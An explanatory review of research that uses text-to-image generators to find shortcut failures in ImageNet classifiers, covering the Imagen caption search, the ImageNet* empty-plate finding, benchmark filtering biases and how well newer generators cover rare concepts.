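| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.0032% | 625,000 |
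| Fly | 0.48% | Bee: 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee: 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 1.73% | 1,200 |

The captions raised the overall failure rates by factors of about 6, 9 and 7, and the rates of the chosen wrong answers by factors of 14, 497 and 3,721. Even the largest of these increases brings the rate up to only 1.73%. With a green background, the classifier still labels a Persian cat as a snow leopard just 32 times in a million. That increase is real, but few users of a cat classifier would ever notice it. Each rate is based on 20 errors, so the true factor is probably between 8 and 27.

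The flower is a clear shortcut, presumably because bees in ImageNet photographs often sit on flowers. I would call the net a shortcut only with qualification, since a picture of a netted crayfish contains something very like a chainlink fence.

Wiles and colleagues attribute this second case to the classifier's inability to tell which object is the main subject. An entomologist might have listed flowers in advance but would have been less likely to list nets, though nets seem obvious once the search has found them.

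The larger run produced stranger candidates. The classifier labelled 18% of envelopes with red and blue stripes as ambulances, and 3% of airliners with seats in the foreground as minibuses. Hardly anyone would put striped envelopes on a list of attributes, so these errors would be good examples of unanticipated shortcuts if they also occurred in real photographs.

### Checks on other generators and on real photographs

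To check whether the failures were specific to Imagen, the researchers made 30 pictures per description with OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. They did this only for flies and crayfish, which had the higher failure rates.

| Source | Flies called bees | Flies on flowers called bees | Crayfish called fences | Crayfish in nets called fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
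| DALL·E 2 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Google Image Search | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

A third generator, Stable Diffusion, gave a similar result for crayfish, where total failures rose from 4 to 16. For flies, they rose only from 1 to 2.

The photographs are the most important evidence, but there are few of them. If flowers and nets made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flower photographs about one time in four, and all four fence errors would fall among the net photographs about one time in eighteen. Together with the generated pictures, this is decent evidence that both failures are real. But Imagen's rates seem to greatly understate the problem. At those rates, the 60 photographs of flies on flowers and crayfish in nets should have produced less than one of these errors on average, and they produced six.

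The flower also caused errors, though much less often, in ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/8, which are more accurate classifiers with a different design. It raised the rate at which they called a fly a bee from 2 in a million to 228 in a million for ViT-B/32 and 27 in a million for ViT-B/8.

For the 36 additional pairs, Wiles and colleagues downloaded the first 100 search results for each description and tested five ResNet-50s on them. In six pairs, the chosen error became more common. For example, the models misclassified flying robins as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. In the other 30 pairs, the error never occurred with either description. The researchers write that this is presumably because there were too few photographs.

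That explanation works for errors with a rate well below 1%, but not for feather boas. The classifier mistook white, fluffy boas for Maltese dogs in 41.67% of Imagen's pictures. This figure appears to be 5 pictures out of 12, so the true rate could be as low as 15%, but even then the chance of no such error in 100 matching photographs would be less than one in a million. Five other pairs with generated rates above 12%, including envelopes mistaken for ambulances, also produced no errors in the photographs. Either the search engine returned photographs that didn't match the descriptions, or Imagen's boas look more like dogs than real boas do.

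When the researchers checked 2,000 Imagen pictures across 200 classes, 1.45% showed an object from the wrong family. This error rate is higher than the classifier's failure rate on plain cats, flies or crayfish. Imagen's errors may be concentrated in other classes (porcupines were the only class it got wrong systematically), but in some classes a good part of the "failures" could be cases where the classifier correctly labeled a picture of the wrong object.

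### How often a condition has to appear

A search that samples at random depends on how often the generator happens to show the troublesome condition. Showing it once isn't enough, because the target model also has to fail. If the condition appears in a share $q$ of the pictures and the target model fails on a share $r$ of those, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in $N$ independent pictures is

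$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - (1 - qr)^N.$$

For a 95% chance, $N$ has to be about $3/(qr)$.

If a condition makes the target model fail 5% of the time and appears in one picture out of 10, then $qr$ is 0.005, and 1,000 pictures have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such failure. If the condition appears in only one picture out of 10,000, that chance falls to 0.5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 600,000 pictures. Even ordinary conditions can be this rare. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, the rarest combination of colour, background and car type was rarer than one in 10,000 with a plain prompt for a car.

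The same arithmetic explains the 9.1 million cat pictures. A plain Persian cat was misclassified as a snow leopard 2.2 times in a million, so each error took about 455,000 pictures on average, and 20 errors took about 9.1 million. Even a 95% chance of finding a single error would have required about 1.4 million pictures.

The multipliers also reveal how rarely Imagen shows each condition unasked. The errors on plain pictures include those caused by the condition, so

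$$P(\bar{y} \mid y) \geq q \, P(\bar{y} \mid z, y), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad q \leq \frac{1}{\text{multiplier}}.$$

If nets and flowers mislead the classifier as often in plain pictures as in pictures whose prompts asked for them, nets appear in at most one in 3,721 plain crayfish pictures and flowers in at most one in 497 plain fly pictures. A person looking through a thousand plain crayfish pictures would probably not see a net. The best argument for the method is that, with millions of pictures, it can find a condition that its generator hardly ever produces.

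### The cats in the snow

The search still missed snow. When Wiles and colleagues added "it is walking in the snow" to the cat prompt by hand, the overall failure rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the green background the search had found. The rate for snow leopard was 0.016%, five times the rate with the green background.

The reasoning above implies that snow appears in at most about one in 73 plain cat pictures, since otherwise the plain error rate would have been higher. If it appeared in one in 1,000, the 9.1 million pictures would have included about 9,100 snowy cats, but only one or two of the 20 snow-leopard errors would have come from them. If it appeared in one in 10,000, the chance that any of the 20 errors was a snowy cat would have been about 14%. The researchers use this case to show that a random search is unlikely to find rare failures.

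Snow is an ordinary thing to test, however, and Vendrow and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues both included it. An auditor with a short typed list of backgrounds would probably have needed only a few hundred pictures to find the failure this search missed in 9.1 million, but might never have thought to put nets on the list.

Imagen can also make a condition too easy to find. It draws blue crayfish far more often than they occur in nature (9% against about 0.01%), so the search would need roughly 900 times fewer pictures to find that a classifier had trouble with them than if it sampled crayfish from nature. The comparison is slightly unfair, because blue crayfish are probably more common in photographs than in streams, since people keep them in aquariums and photograph them. But an auditor who took Imagen's frequencies at face value would still probably overestimate how much such a failure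 matters.

The falling lawnmower is at the other extreme. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, found this photograph while studying how individual ImageNet pictures affect classifiers that developers later adapt to other tasks. Including it in the training data made an adapted classifier worse at recognising an airplane of a similar shape, so even a scene this odd can influence a model. Wiles and colleagues didn't measure how often Imagen draws such a scene from a plain prompt. If it appeared in one lawnmower picture out of 10 million and the classifier failed every time, they would need 30 million pictures for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

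### Starting closer to the failures

A search can generate fewer pictures if it starts where failures are more likely. In a second experiment, Wiles and colleagues had the captioning model describe the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, which classifiers tend to get wrong. They generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption and found 12,332 failures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a ViT. A second ResNet, which the team had trained from a different random start, also misclassified 78% of the ResNet failures.

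This version produced one of the paper's most interesting suspicions, that a hand in the picture may lead the ViT to answer "snail". The ViT had mistaken a mushroom for a snail. The ten ImageNet training pictures whose representations in the model were most similar to the mushroom's all showed snails, with features such as human skin and grass in the background that the most similar mushroom pictures lacked. Few auditors would think to test whether a hand is a cue for "snail". The researchers inferred this cue from the similar pictures and did not test it by removing the hand to see whether the answer changed. This version is also less open-ended, because it starts with failures that somebody had already collected.

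They also suggest steering the search towards failures instead of sampling at random, as Augustin and colleagues later did by adjusting generated pictures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images, using reinforcement learning to reward a questioner for finding failures. The questioner found 126 failures, a modest gain over the 109 found by the best competing method, but its trained versions also found failures in 11 kinds of skill that no other method had explored. Some of the newer kinds appeared only late in training, after the questioner had exploited the model's more basic weaknesses.

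### Far fewer failures than on real photographs

Perhaps the most important evidence about coverage in the Imagen paper is in a footnote. On ImageNet's own test photographs, the same classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. On Imagen's plain pictures, it failed on 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93%. The rates on real photographs are about 145, 17 and 19 times as high.

These percentages are based on very few photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 50 validation photographs and 100 test photographs per class. The test labels aren't public, so researchers often test on the validation set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does. If Wiles and colleagues did the same, their percentages correspond to 8, 4 and 9 failures out of 50. The true rates could then be anywhere from about 7% to 29% for cats, 2% to 19% for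 flies, and 9% to 31% for crayfish. Even the lowest of these figures, 2% for flies, is more than four times the rate on generated pictures, so small samples can't explain the gap.

Wrong labels in ImageNet probably can't explain it either, since its creators found only 5 errors when they checked 1,500 test photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's pictures are more "canonical and conservative" than real ones. Imagen therefore has a low $q$ for many of the conditions that make real photographs difficult, and the search generates millions of pictures that cover the easy part of the problem. An auditor could apparently have found eight failures on Persian cats in ImageNet's 50 photographs, but would need about 7,300 Imagen pictures to find as many.

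Ordinary test sets of real photographs are too small to measure an error that occurs twice in a million pictures. The classifier didn't call any of the 50 cat photographs in ImageNet's test set a snow leopard, but this shows only that the error rate is probably below 6%. Imagen can generate enough pictures to measure the rate, but only for its own cats, and the checks on flies and crayfish suggest that rates on real photographs may be many times higher.

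### When the caption misses the cause

The search can also lose a failure it has already found. One crayfish was classified as a chainlink fence for a reason that was easy to see but hard to put into a short caption. A prompt built from Flamingo's description produces other orange crayfish that face the camera, but without whatever made the first one look like a fence. The classifier presumably gets most of them right, so the failure rate stays low, the program discards the caption, and the search would report nothing.

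Grouping can have a similar effect. If a group mixes pictures that failed for different reasons, a single caption may not describe any of those reasons well. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss failures this way, though the failures they do find remain valid.

A better captioning model would only partly solve this problem, because the generator also has to draw what the caption describes. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost between caption and image. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, described the same 10,000 images. A classifier trained on the captions identified which model had written them more than 99% of the time. When image generators drew the captions, a classifier trained on the resulting pictures identified the captioning model at most 50% of the time, where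 chance is 33%.

Some of this loss is harmless, since a picture can't show a writer's phrasing. But when Tao and colleagues reduced the captions to keywords, the results were still 93% for text and 43% for pictures. They found that the generated pictures often lost differences in detail, colour, texture and the arrangement of objects, all of which can also mislead a classifier.

The captioning models also differed in what they described. Claude often mentioned the lighting, Gemini the camera angle, and GPT-4o the main objects and layout. An auditor who chooses one of them for such a search is therefore choosing part of the attribute vocabulary, perhaps without realising it.

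### What an empty search would prove

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in an essay that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the same essay allowed an exception for programs with a finite set of possible inputs, because a tester can try them all. Digital pictures are also finite in number, but there are too many to test. The number of possible colour pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for a ResNet-50, has more than 360,000 digits.

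A search that samples pictures can still set a limit on failures, and the formula shows what kind of limit. If $N$ pictures contain no failure under some condition, an auditor can be 95% confident that $qr$ is below about $3/N$. The limit on the failure rate itself is then

$$r < \frac{3}{Nq}.$$

After a million pictures without a failure, a condition that appears in one picture out of 10 can have a failure rate of at most 0.003%. For a condition that appears in one out of 10,000, the limit is 3%. For one that appears in one out of a million, the formula gives 300%, so the classifier might fail every time. The auditor also has to know $q$, which nobody has measured for a condition that nobody has thought of.

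A failure that the search does find can be checked on real photographs, without this reasoning about Imagen's tendencies. The classifier misclassified four real photographs of crayfish in nets as chainlink fences, and anyone can repeat that test with more photographs.

Wiles and colleagues expect their method to improve as generators do. But even if a generator matched the true distribution of images, a guarantee would cover only the failure rate over all the pictures people take. It would reveal little about a condition that is rare in reality, because real rarity lowers $q$ just as rarity in the generator's output does. A car maker who needs to know how a classifier behaves in a once-a-year snowstorm would still have to include snow in the prompt.

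## When the generator has habits of its own: ImageNet* and the empty plates

A tester who puts a condition in the prompt still leaves the rest of the picture to the generator. If the generator has a habit that affects the target model, the tester can easily mistake the habit's effect for the condition's. For example, Vendrow and colleagues used a generator that almost always drew plates without food, which made a classifier look unable to recognise plates on grass. Their remedy, ImageNet*, makes the generator imitate ImageNet's photographs. It measures the effect of grass much better, but they found the classifier's real weakness, empty plates, only because the original generator did not match the dataset.

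### Plates in the grass

Vendrow and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The classifier recognised only 2% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion produced from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The grass setting lowered accuracy far less on pictures from ImageNet*.

| Pictures | Recognised as a plate |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, plate in the grass | 2% |
| ImageNet*, plate | 90% |
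| ImageNet*, plate in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet*, empty plate | 6% |

The plates in ImageNet's photographs usually hold food, but the plates Stable Diffusion generated were nearly always empty, even when the prompt mentioned neither grass nor food. The last row of the table shows that leaving the plate empty is enough to make the classifier fail, without any other change.

The researchers also photographed a plate with and without food, both on a table and in the grass, and ran the classifier on the photographs. This design can separate the effect of emptiness from that of grass, and they present the results as confirmation that emptiness is the cause. They show the classifier's answers for individual photographs but give no error rate, so the check supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

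A simple control would have been enough to rule out grass as the cause of the low accuracy. Wiles and colleagues always compare a condition with plain pictures from the same generator. For Stable Diffusion's plates, that comparison would have shown very low accuracy both with and without grass. But it would have revealed almost nothing about the effect of grass, because an accuracy near zero can barely fall further. Measuring that effect requires plates that the classifier can normally recognise.

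### One new word for each class

Vendrow and colleagues use the term "dataset interface" for any tool that takes a dataset and a requested change and returns pictures that otherwise fit the dataset. They built theirs with Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) developed in *An Image is Worth One Word* for people who want pictures of a particular thing, such as their own cat.

A text-to-image model first converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Textual Inversion adds a made-up word, $S_*$, and looks for an embedding that makes the model draw the cat. The program takes three to five photographs of the cat, adds noise to them, and has the model estimate that noise from prompts such as "a photo of $S_*$". It then adjusts the embedding $v$ to make the estimates as accurate as possible:

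$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. The model stays unchanged, so it can still combine the new word with ordinary ones, as in "$S_*$ on the beach".

For ImageNet*, Vendrow and colleagues learned one such word for each of the 1,000 classes from that class's training photographs. To test plates on grass, they replace "plate" in the prompt with the word learned for plates. Because this word is learned from a whole class rather than from a few photographs of one cat, it stands for whatever the class's photographs tend to have in common, which for plates includes food. It probably also favours typical pictures over rare ones, because a kind of plate that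 appears in 1% of the photographs contributes only about 1% of the error that the program minimises.

Textual Inversion is still in use, and *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes it as popular because it is lightweight. DreamBooth, which retrains the generator itself, reproduces subjects more faithfully but takes much more computing power. Vendrow and colleagues say DreamBooth could also work for a dataset interface, but might make the generator worse at depicting other things.

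*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same matching to 100 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the pictures made from class names and 74% of those made from learned words. With learned words, the pictures' statistical distance from ImageNet's photographs (FID) also fell from 33.8 to 27.1, so they are closer to the dataset but still some way from it.

### The case for matching

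Vendrow and colleagues argue that without matching, testers will misread the cause of a failure. A developer who believed the 2% figure might pay to collect thousands of photographs of plates on grass and retrain the classifier. If those plates held food, the new classifier could still fail on an empty plate on a kitchen table.

Photographs from the web have the same problem. When the researchers searched Bing for plates with utensils, they also got almost exclusively empty plates. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* found a broader mismatch by recreating ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of web images, through a search of its captions. Pictures within a class were far more alike in the original ImageNet than in the recreation, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the recreation. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's pictures, so plates are unlikely to be the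 only class where the images it generates differ from ImageNet's.

An average over many classes can hide such a case. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) found that plain generated pictures of ImageNet classes lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, and they conclude that the much larger drops in their stress test don't come from the pictures being synthetic. That is reasonable for the average, but if accuracy on one class in 1,000 fell from 90% to 2%, overall accuracy would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

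However, matching applies only to the object. The other words in the prompt can still lead the generator to add details nobody requested, such as the stereotyped makeup and clothing in LANCE's edits. Even the drop from 90% to 75% on ImageNet* may not be entirely due to grass. If the words "in the grass" made another 16% to 18% of the plates empty, that alone would explain the whole drop. Counting the empty plates in both sets would settle the question. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their matched pictures still contain confounders, so they can't always attribute a failure to the condition they requested.

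### What the mismatch brought to light

Vendrow and colleagues treat the empty plates as a source of error, which they are for anyone trying to measure the effect of grass. But their example also suggests that details a generator adds unprompted can reveal failures nobody was looking for, which they don't discuss. The classifier had much more trouble with empty plates than with grass, and the researchers discovered this by accident. Stable Diffusion drew empty plates that nobody had requested, the classifier failed on them, and the researchers noticed what the pictures had in common. They used ImageNet* to generate empty plates deliberately only after that.

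If they had started with ImageNet*, they would probably have missed this. The 90% accuracy on its plain plates limits how many of them can be empty. Suppose the classifier recognises 6% of the empty plates and all of the others. The share $e$ of empty plates must then satisfy

$$0.06\,e + (1 - e) \geq 0.90, \quad \text{so} \quad e \leq 0.106.$$

At most about one plate in nine is empty, and possibly none are. The published benchmark covers 23 conditions, including grass, snow, fog, five colours and the presence of a flower. Emptiness isn't one of them, so the plate scores wouldn't reveal it.

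An open-ended search might still succeed if the matched generator produced a few empty plates. If 5% were empty, they would account for almost half of the classifier's errors on plain plates, and a captioning model might well mention the missing food.

A generator matched to a dataset also reproduces its correlations. This helps isolate a requested change, because the food stays on the plate when the background changes. But a test can expose a shortcut only by breaking the correlation behind it, and a matched generator rarely does that unless prompted to. Matched pictures may be easier partly because they restore cues the classifier relies on, which may explain some of the rise from 68% to 74% that Dünkel and colleagues measured.

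The class "stage" in ImageNet* is another example. Vendrow and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they prompted for an empty stage with no audience. But accuracy was low on Stable Diffusion's pictures of stages whatever condition the prompt named, so a tester without matched pictures could have blamed almost any condition.

Testers could use the mismatch deliberately by comparing, for each class, the target model's accuracy on pictures made from the class name with its accuracy on pictures made from the learned word. A large gap would suggest that the generator's habits had broken a correlation the model depends on. Testers could then look at both sets, name the difference and test it with the matched generator, which is roughly what happened with the plates. This would take little effort, since it needs only plain pictures. But it would find a shortcut only where the generator's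 habits differ from the dataset's. If both nearly always show cows on grass, the gap would be close to zero and the shortcut would stay hidden.

Matching can also reproduce a dataset's mistakes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) examines the class "tiger cat", defined as domestic cats with striped coats. A version of CLIP labelled 24% of the class's training photographs as tigers, and the researchers accept this as an estimate of how many actually show tigers. A generator prompted with a word learned from those photographs may sometimes produce a tiger, and a classifier trained on the same photographs could be marked correct for calling that tiger a tiger cat.

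Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. ImageNet's creators found a much lower error rate when they checked the test photographs, so wrong labels may explain more of the gap between real photographs and Imagen's pictures than their figure suggests.

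### Does an empty plate belong to the class?

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that lists the different senses of each English word. The class "plate" refers to a main course served on a plate, and it comes between "menu" and "guacamole" in ImageNet's list. By that definition, an empty plate isn't a "plate", so the classifier is right to reject it.

Vendrow and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet* also fell sharply for plates with blueberries. The definition would explain this too, because blueberries aren't a main course. Evidently, having some food on the plate isn't enough for the classifier to label it correctly.

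It is less certain that the definition determined which photographs went into the class. Kisel and colleagues explain that ImageNet's creators gathered pictures from the web and showed them to crowd workers with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and the workers only had to confirm that the object was there. Some classes therefore contain photographs that don't match their definitions. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses. Volkov and colleagues likewise found that class names often don't match the pictures, and had their annotators look at the photographs before writing a working definition for each class.

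Whether food counts as a shortcut depends on the task. It is a shortcut for a robot that clears tables, because the robot has to find plates after people have eaten, but an app that recognises meals is supposed to look for food. The finding is useful in both cases, since most people who download a classifier with a class called "plate" will expect it to recognise an empty one.

### How the filter decides what to keep

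The CLIP filter that Vendrow and colleagues use compares each picture with two phrases, such as "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass", and has a separate threshold for each. The threshold for the object comes from real photographs. The researchers set the threshold for the condition by looking at a few pictures at each of several levels of similarity and choosing the lowest level at which all the pictures they looked at showed the condition.

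| Requested condition | Yield |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| Orange object | 41.0% |
| Embroidery | 33.0% |
| Together with a person | 29.9% |

In the first row, 92.6% of the plain generated pictures passed the object threshold, which only 80% of real ImageNet photographs would pass. By CLIP's measure, the generated pictures fit the class name better than real photographs do. This agrees with Wiles and colleagues' impression that Imagen's pictures are unusually canonical. A filter of this kind favours typical pictures, so the good pictures it discards are probably the odd ones that a stress test needs.

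Dünkel and colleagues measured the effect by having people check generated pictures in which snow or a cartoon style became gradually stronger. A filter based on CLIP's text similarity caught 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object, but it also discarded 36% of those that did. Many of the discarded pictures were hard to classify, so a ResNet-50 appeared to lose less accuracy on the filtered set than on the hand-checked one. The researchers chose their own thresholds, so the 36% doesn't apply directly to ImageNet*, though ImageNet* probably has the same bias.

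Their own filter also compares each altered picture with its unaltered version. It caught 88% of the bad pictures and discarded only 12% of the good ones. For the final benchmark, they generated each scene at six strengths of a condition and kept it only if all six versions were valid, which left 192,168 of 420,000 pictures. Comparisons between strengths are therefore fair, because every strength uses the same scenes. But a scene that becomes unrecognisable in heavy snow is also removed from the light snow test, so even the easier tests lack some difficult scenes.

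Replacing CLIP with an object detector doesn't remove the problem. Sivakumar and colleagues compared their detector with human judgments on 699 pictures. It rejected 99 in which people saw the object and accepted 79 in which they didn't. They call the 84% figure recall in one place and precision in another. Depending on which is right, the detector rejected 16% to 19% of the valid pictures, and 13% to 16% of the pictures it accepted lacked the object. It rejected one picture because the dragonfly in it was hard to see against the turtle behind it. That picture is worth keeping because a classifier might well fail on it too.

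They also filter captions before generating any pictures, discarding those that a language model scores as too improbable. This is meant to remove nonsense, but it could also remove descriptions of rare, real scenes. It also doesn't reliably catch implausible captions, since one describing a dragonfly "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" passed.

### How hard conditions drop out of the score

Filtering can also remove whole classes. Vendrow and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures per condition, or 50 per class, and counted a class only if at least five pictures remained after filtering. This rule avoids accuracies based on two or three pictures, which would be mostly noise, but it may remove the classes for which the condition matters most.

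The table describes an invented benchmark of four classes, each pictured in the rain. The generator easily draws umbrellas in the rain but usually puts candles indoors. The last column shows the accuracy a tester would measure with plenty of valid pictures.

| Class | Pictures that pass, out of 50 | Accuracy without rain | Accuracy in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Taxi | 30 | 90% | 80% |
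| Dog | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Candle | 3 | 90% | 20% |

Over all four classes, rain lowers the average accuracy from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 percentage points. With only three candles left, the rule removes that class, which raises the average in the rain to 80% and reduces the drop to 10 points. Vendrow and colleagues calculate the accuracy without the condition from the same surviving classes. This keeps the comparison fair for those classes, but it excludes candles from both averages, so the result shows nothing about them.

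The overall yield doesn't show how many classes were lost. In the example it is 46.5%, close to the real figure for rain. A yield of 30% could mean that every class kept about 15 of its 50 pictures, with almost none falling below five, or that 30% of the classes kept everything and the rest kept nothing. The published table lists a yield for each condition but no count of surviving classes.

This also makes it harder to compare conditions. Vendrow and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary accuracy gained more on new backgrounds than on new lighting. If each condition loses different classes, the missing classes could explain some of that difference. Repeating the comparison on only the classes that remain in every condition would help, although that set would be smaller and probably easier.

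A benchmark should therefore report, beside each score, how many classes it covers and which ones it lost, with the yield for every class. Lost classes should appear as untested. The testers should also check a random sample of the rejected pictures by hand to estimate how many valid ones the filter discarded. If it discarded a share $d$ of the valid pictures, and the target model's accuracy on those it kept is $a$, then the accuracy on all valid pictures lies between

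$$a(1-d) \quad \text{and} \quad a(1-d) + d,$$

assuming that the kept pictures are all valid. For a score of 80%, a filter that discards 36% of the valid pictures leaves a range from 51% to 87%. One that discards 12% narrows it to between 70% and 82%. Since filters tend to discard difficult pictures, the true value is probably in the lower part of the range.

Generating more pictures can recover a lost class if its yield isn't zero. At 3 in 50, a tester would need about 330 pictures to get 20 candles in the rain, a small number compared with the Imagen search. But these would still be the 20 pictures that CLIP scores as the closest matches to a candle, so the accuracy on them would probably be too high.

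## Whether newer image generators cover more rare conditions

A generator that reliably drew candles in the rain would make much of this filtering unnecessary. Researchers who built stress tests in 2022 and 2023 expected such generators to arrive. Wiles and colleagues wrote that "as large-scale models improve so will our pipeline", and Prabhu and colleagues expected LANCE to benefit directly from progress in image and text models. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* lists more controllable and reliable image synthesis as a way to overcome PromptAttack's limits.

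Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports the idea that newer image generators cover more rare conditions. Newer generators are much better at drawing an unusual condition when the prompt asks for it, but the ones researchers have compared tend to produce less variety than older generators when it doesn't.

### Conditions that somebody asks for

The GenEval benchmark checks whether pictures show the requested objects, colours, counts and positions. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report that scores on it have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Their paper, *GenOlympiad*, introduces 801 much harder prompts, written with the help of AI. One of the nine kinds of prompt contradicts common knowledge, for example by asking for a football team that gets the lowest score and celebrates its loss. A picture counts as correct only if it meets every hard requirement in its prompt.

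| Generator | Year | Counterfactual prompts fully met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2025 | 7.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2025 | 10.1% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2026 | 14.0% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 2026 | 23.0% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 33.0% |

There are 89 prompts of each kind on average, so any single step in the table could be due to chance, but the rise from 7% to 23% very probably isn't. The true improvement may be larger, because Hu and colleagues exclude pictures when their automatic checker can't locate the relevant objects. This happens more often with weaker generators, sometimes because the picture is bad. The scores are low because the researchers chose prompts that are difficult for leading models, far harder than a tester's request for a cow on a beach.

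*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* found that rewriting the prompt didn't help with some rare concepts, such as a running sunflower with legs. The last row also updates that result, since rewriting evidently helps when both the generator and the language model are strong. Rewriting with a smaller model, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought no gain.

Many stress tests, including LANCE, ImageNet\* and DASH, can't use these generators because they need access to a generator's internal workings, which OpenAI and Google don't provide. PromptAttack needs only prompts and pictures, so it could switch to a closed generator at once. On the same counterfactual prompts, the open generator FLUX.1 dev scored 2.9%, its successor FLUX.2 dev scored 3.6%, and Qwen-Image scored zero.

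Testers would also like to know in advance which conditions a generator can't draw well. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a program that searches for these conditions automatically. It combines 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, so it still works from a fixed list, though a very long one. The program generates 25 pictures per combination, and a vision-language model chooses the best description of each picture from several options. A combination counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt. The program then skips every longer combination that contains the failed one, on the assumption that a generator that can't draw a dog can't draw a jumping dog either.

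For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, the search found 247,430 failures among 439,467 combinations. This count overstates the generator's limits because the cut-off for success is 80%. A combination that is generated correctly in 70% of pictures counts as a failure, though that rate would be plenty for a tester who filters the results. The judge's assessments also matched people's on only about 85% of attributes, so even a perfect generator could score close to the cut-off.

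Newer models fail in more specific ways. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one but could draw a purple one, and FLUX.1 dev often failed to make a camera grey, although other colours worked. A generator's overall score doesn't show these gaps. A tester could search for them among the conditions in a planned stress test and mark as untested any that the generator can't draw.

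### Why rare concepts suffer

The usual explanation is that generators learn best what they see most. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, linked a model's performance on a concept to the concept's frequency in the training data, and found that steady improvement takes exponentially more examples. As a formula, if $n_c$ is the number of training examples of concept $c$,

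$$\text{performance on } c \approx a + b \log_{10} n_c.$$

Each tenfold increase in examples then adds the same amount, $b$. If a developer collects ten times as much data with the same mix of concepts, performance rises by $b$ on every concept, so a concept with 100 examples stays as far behind one with 100,000 as before. The gap closes only once performance on the common concept can't rise any further.

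Later work on image generators supports the same conclusion. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a picture into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Across four generators, concepts common in natural pictures tended to appear to about the same degree in generated ones. The largest errors were for rare concepts, especially ones the generators suppressed.

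Chen and colleagues checked how often the objects and attributes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly appeared in a sample of a million items from its training data. These were less common than others on average, but some, such as badminton, were fairly common, so scarcity isn't the only cause of the failures.

Two common things can also form a rare pair. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. A generator may be able to draw dolphins and thorns separately, but it was trained on so many images of smooth dolphins that the picture drifts towards a smooth dolphin and loses the thorns. This matters for stress tests because exposing a shortcut usually means putting an object where it seldom appears.

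Frequency also affects what a generator draws unasked, and recent generators seem to depart from their training data in the direction of the typical.

### A test of generators as sources of training data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of older and newer image generators. They tested whether better generators make better training data for classifiers, using thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. These included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and several later versions, Sana, FLUX.1, Lumina 2.0 and Qwen-Image.

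With each generator, the researchers made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on these 100,000 pictures alone, then tested it on 50 real photographs per class. In one version, the prompt was just the class name, and in the other it also included GPT-4.1 nano's description of a real ImageNet photograph.

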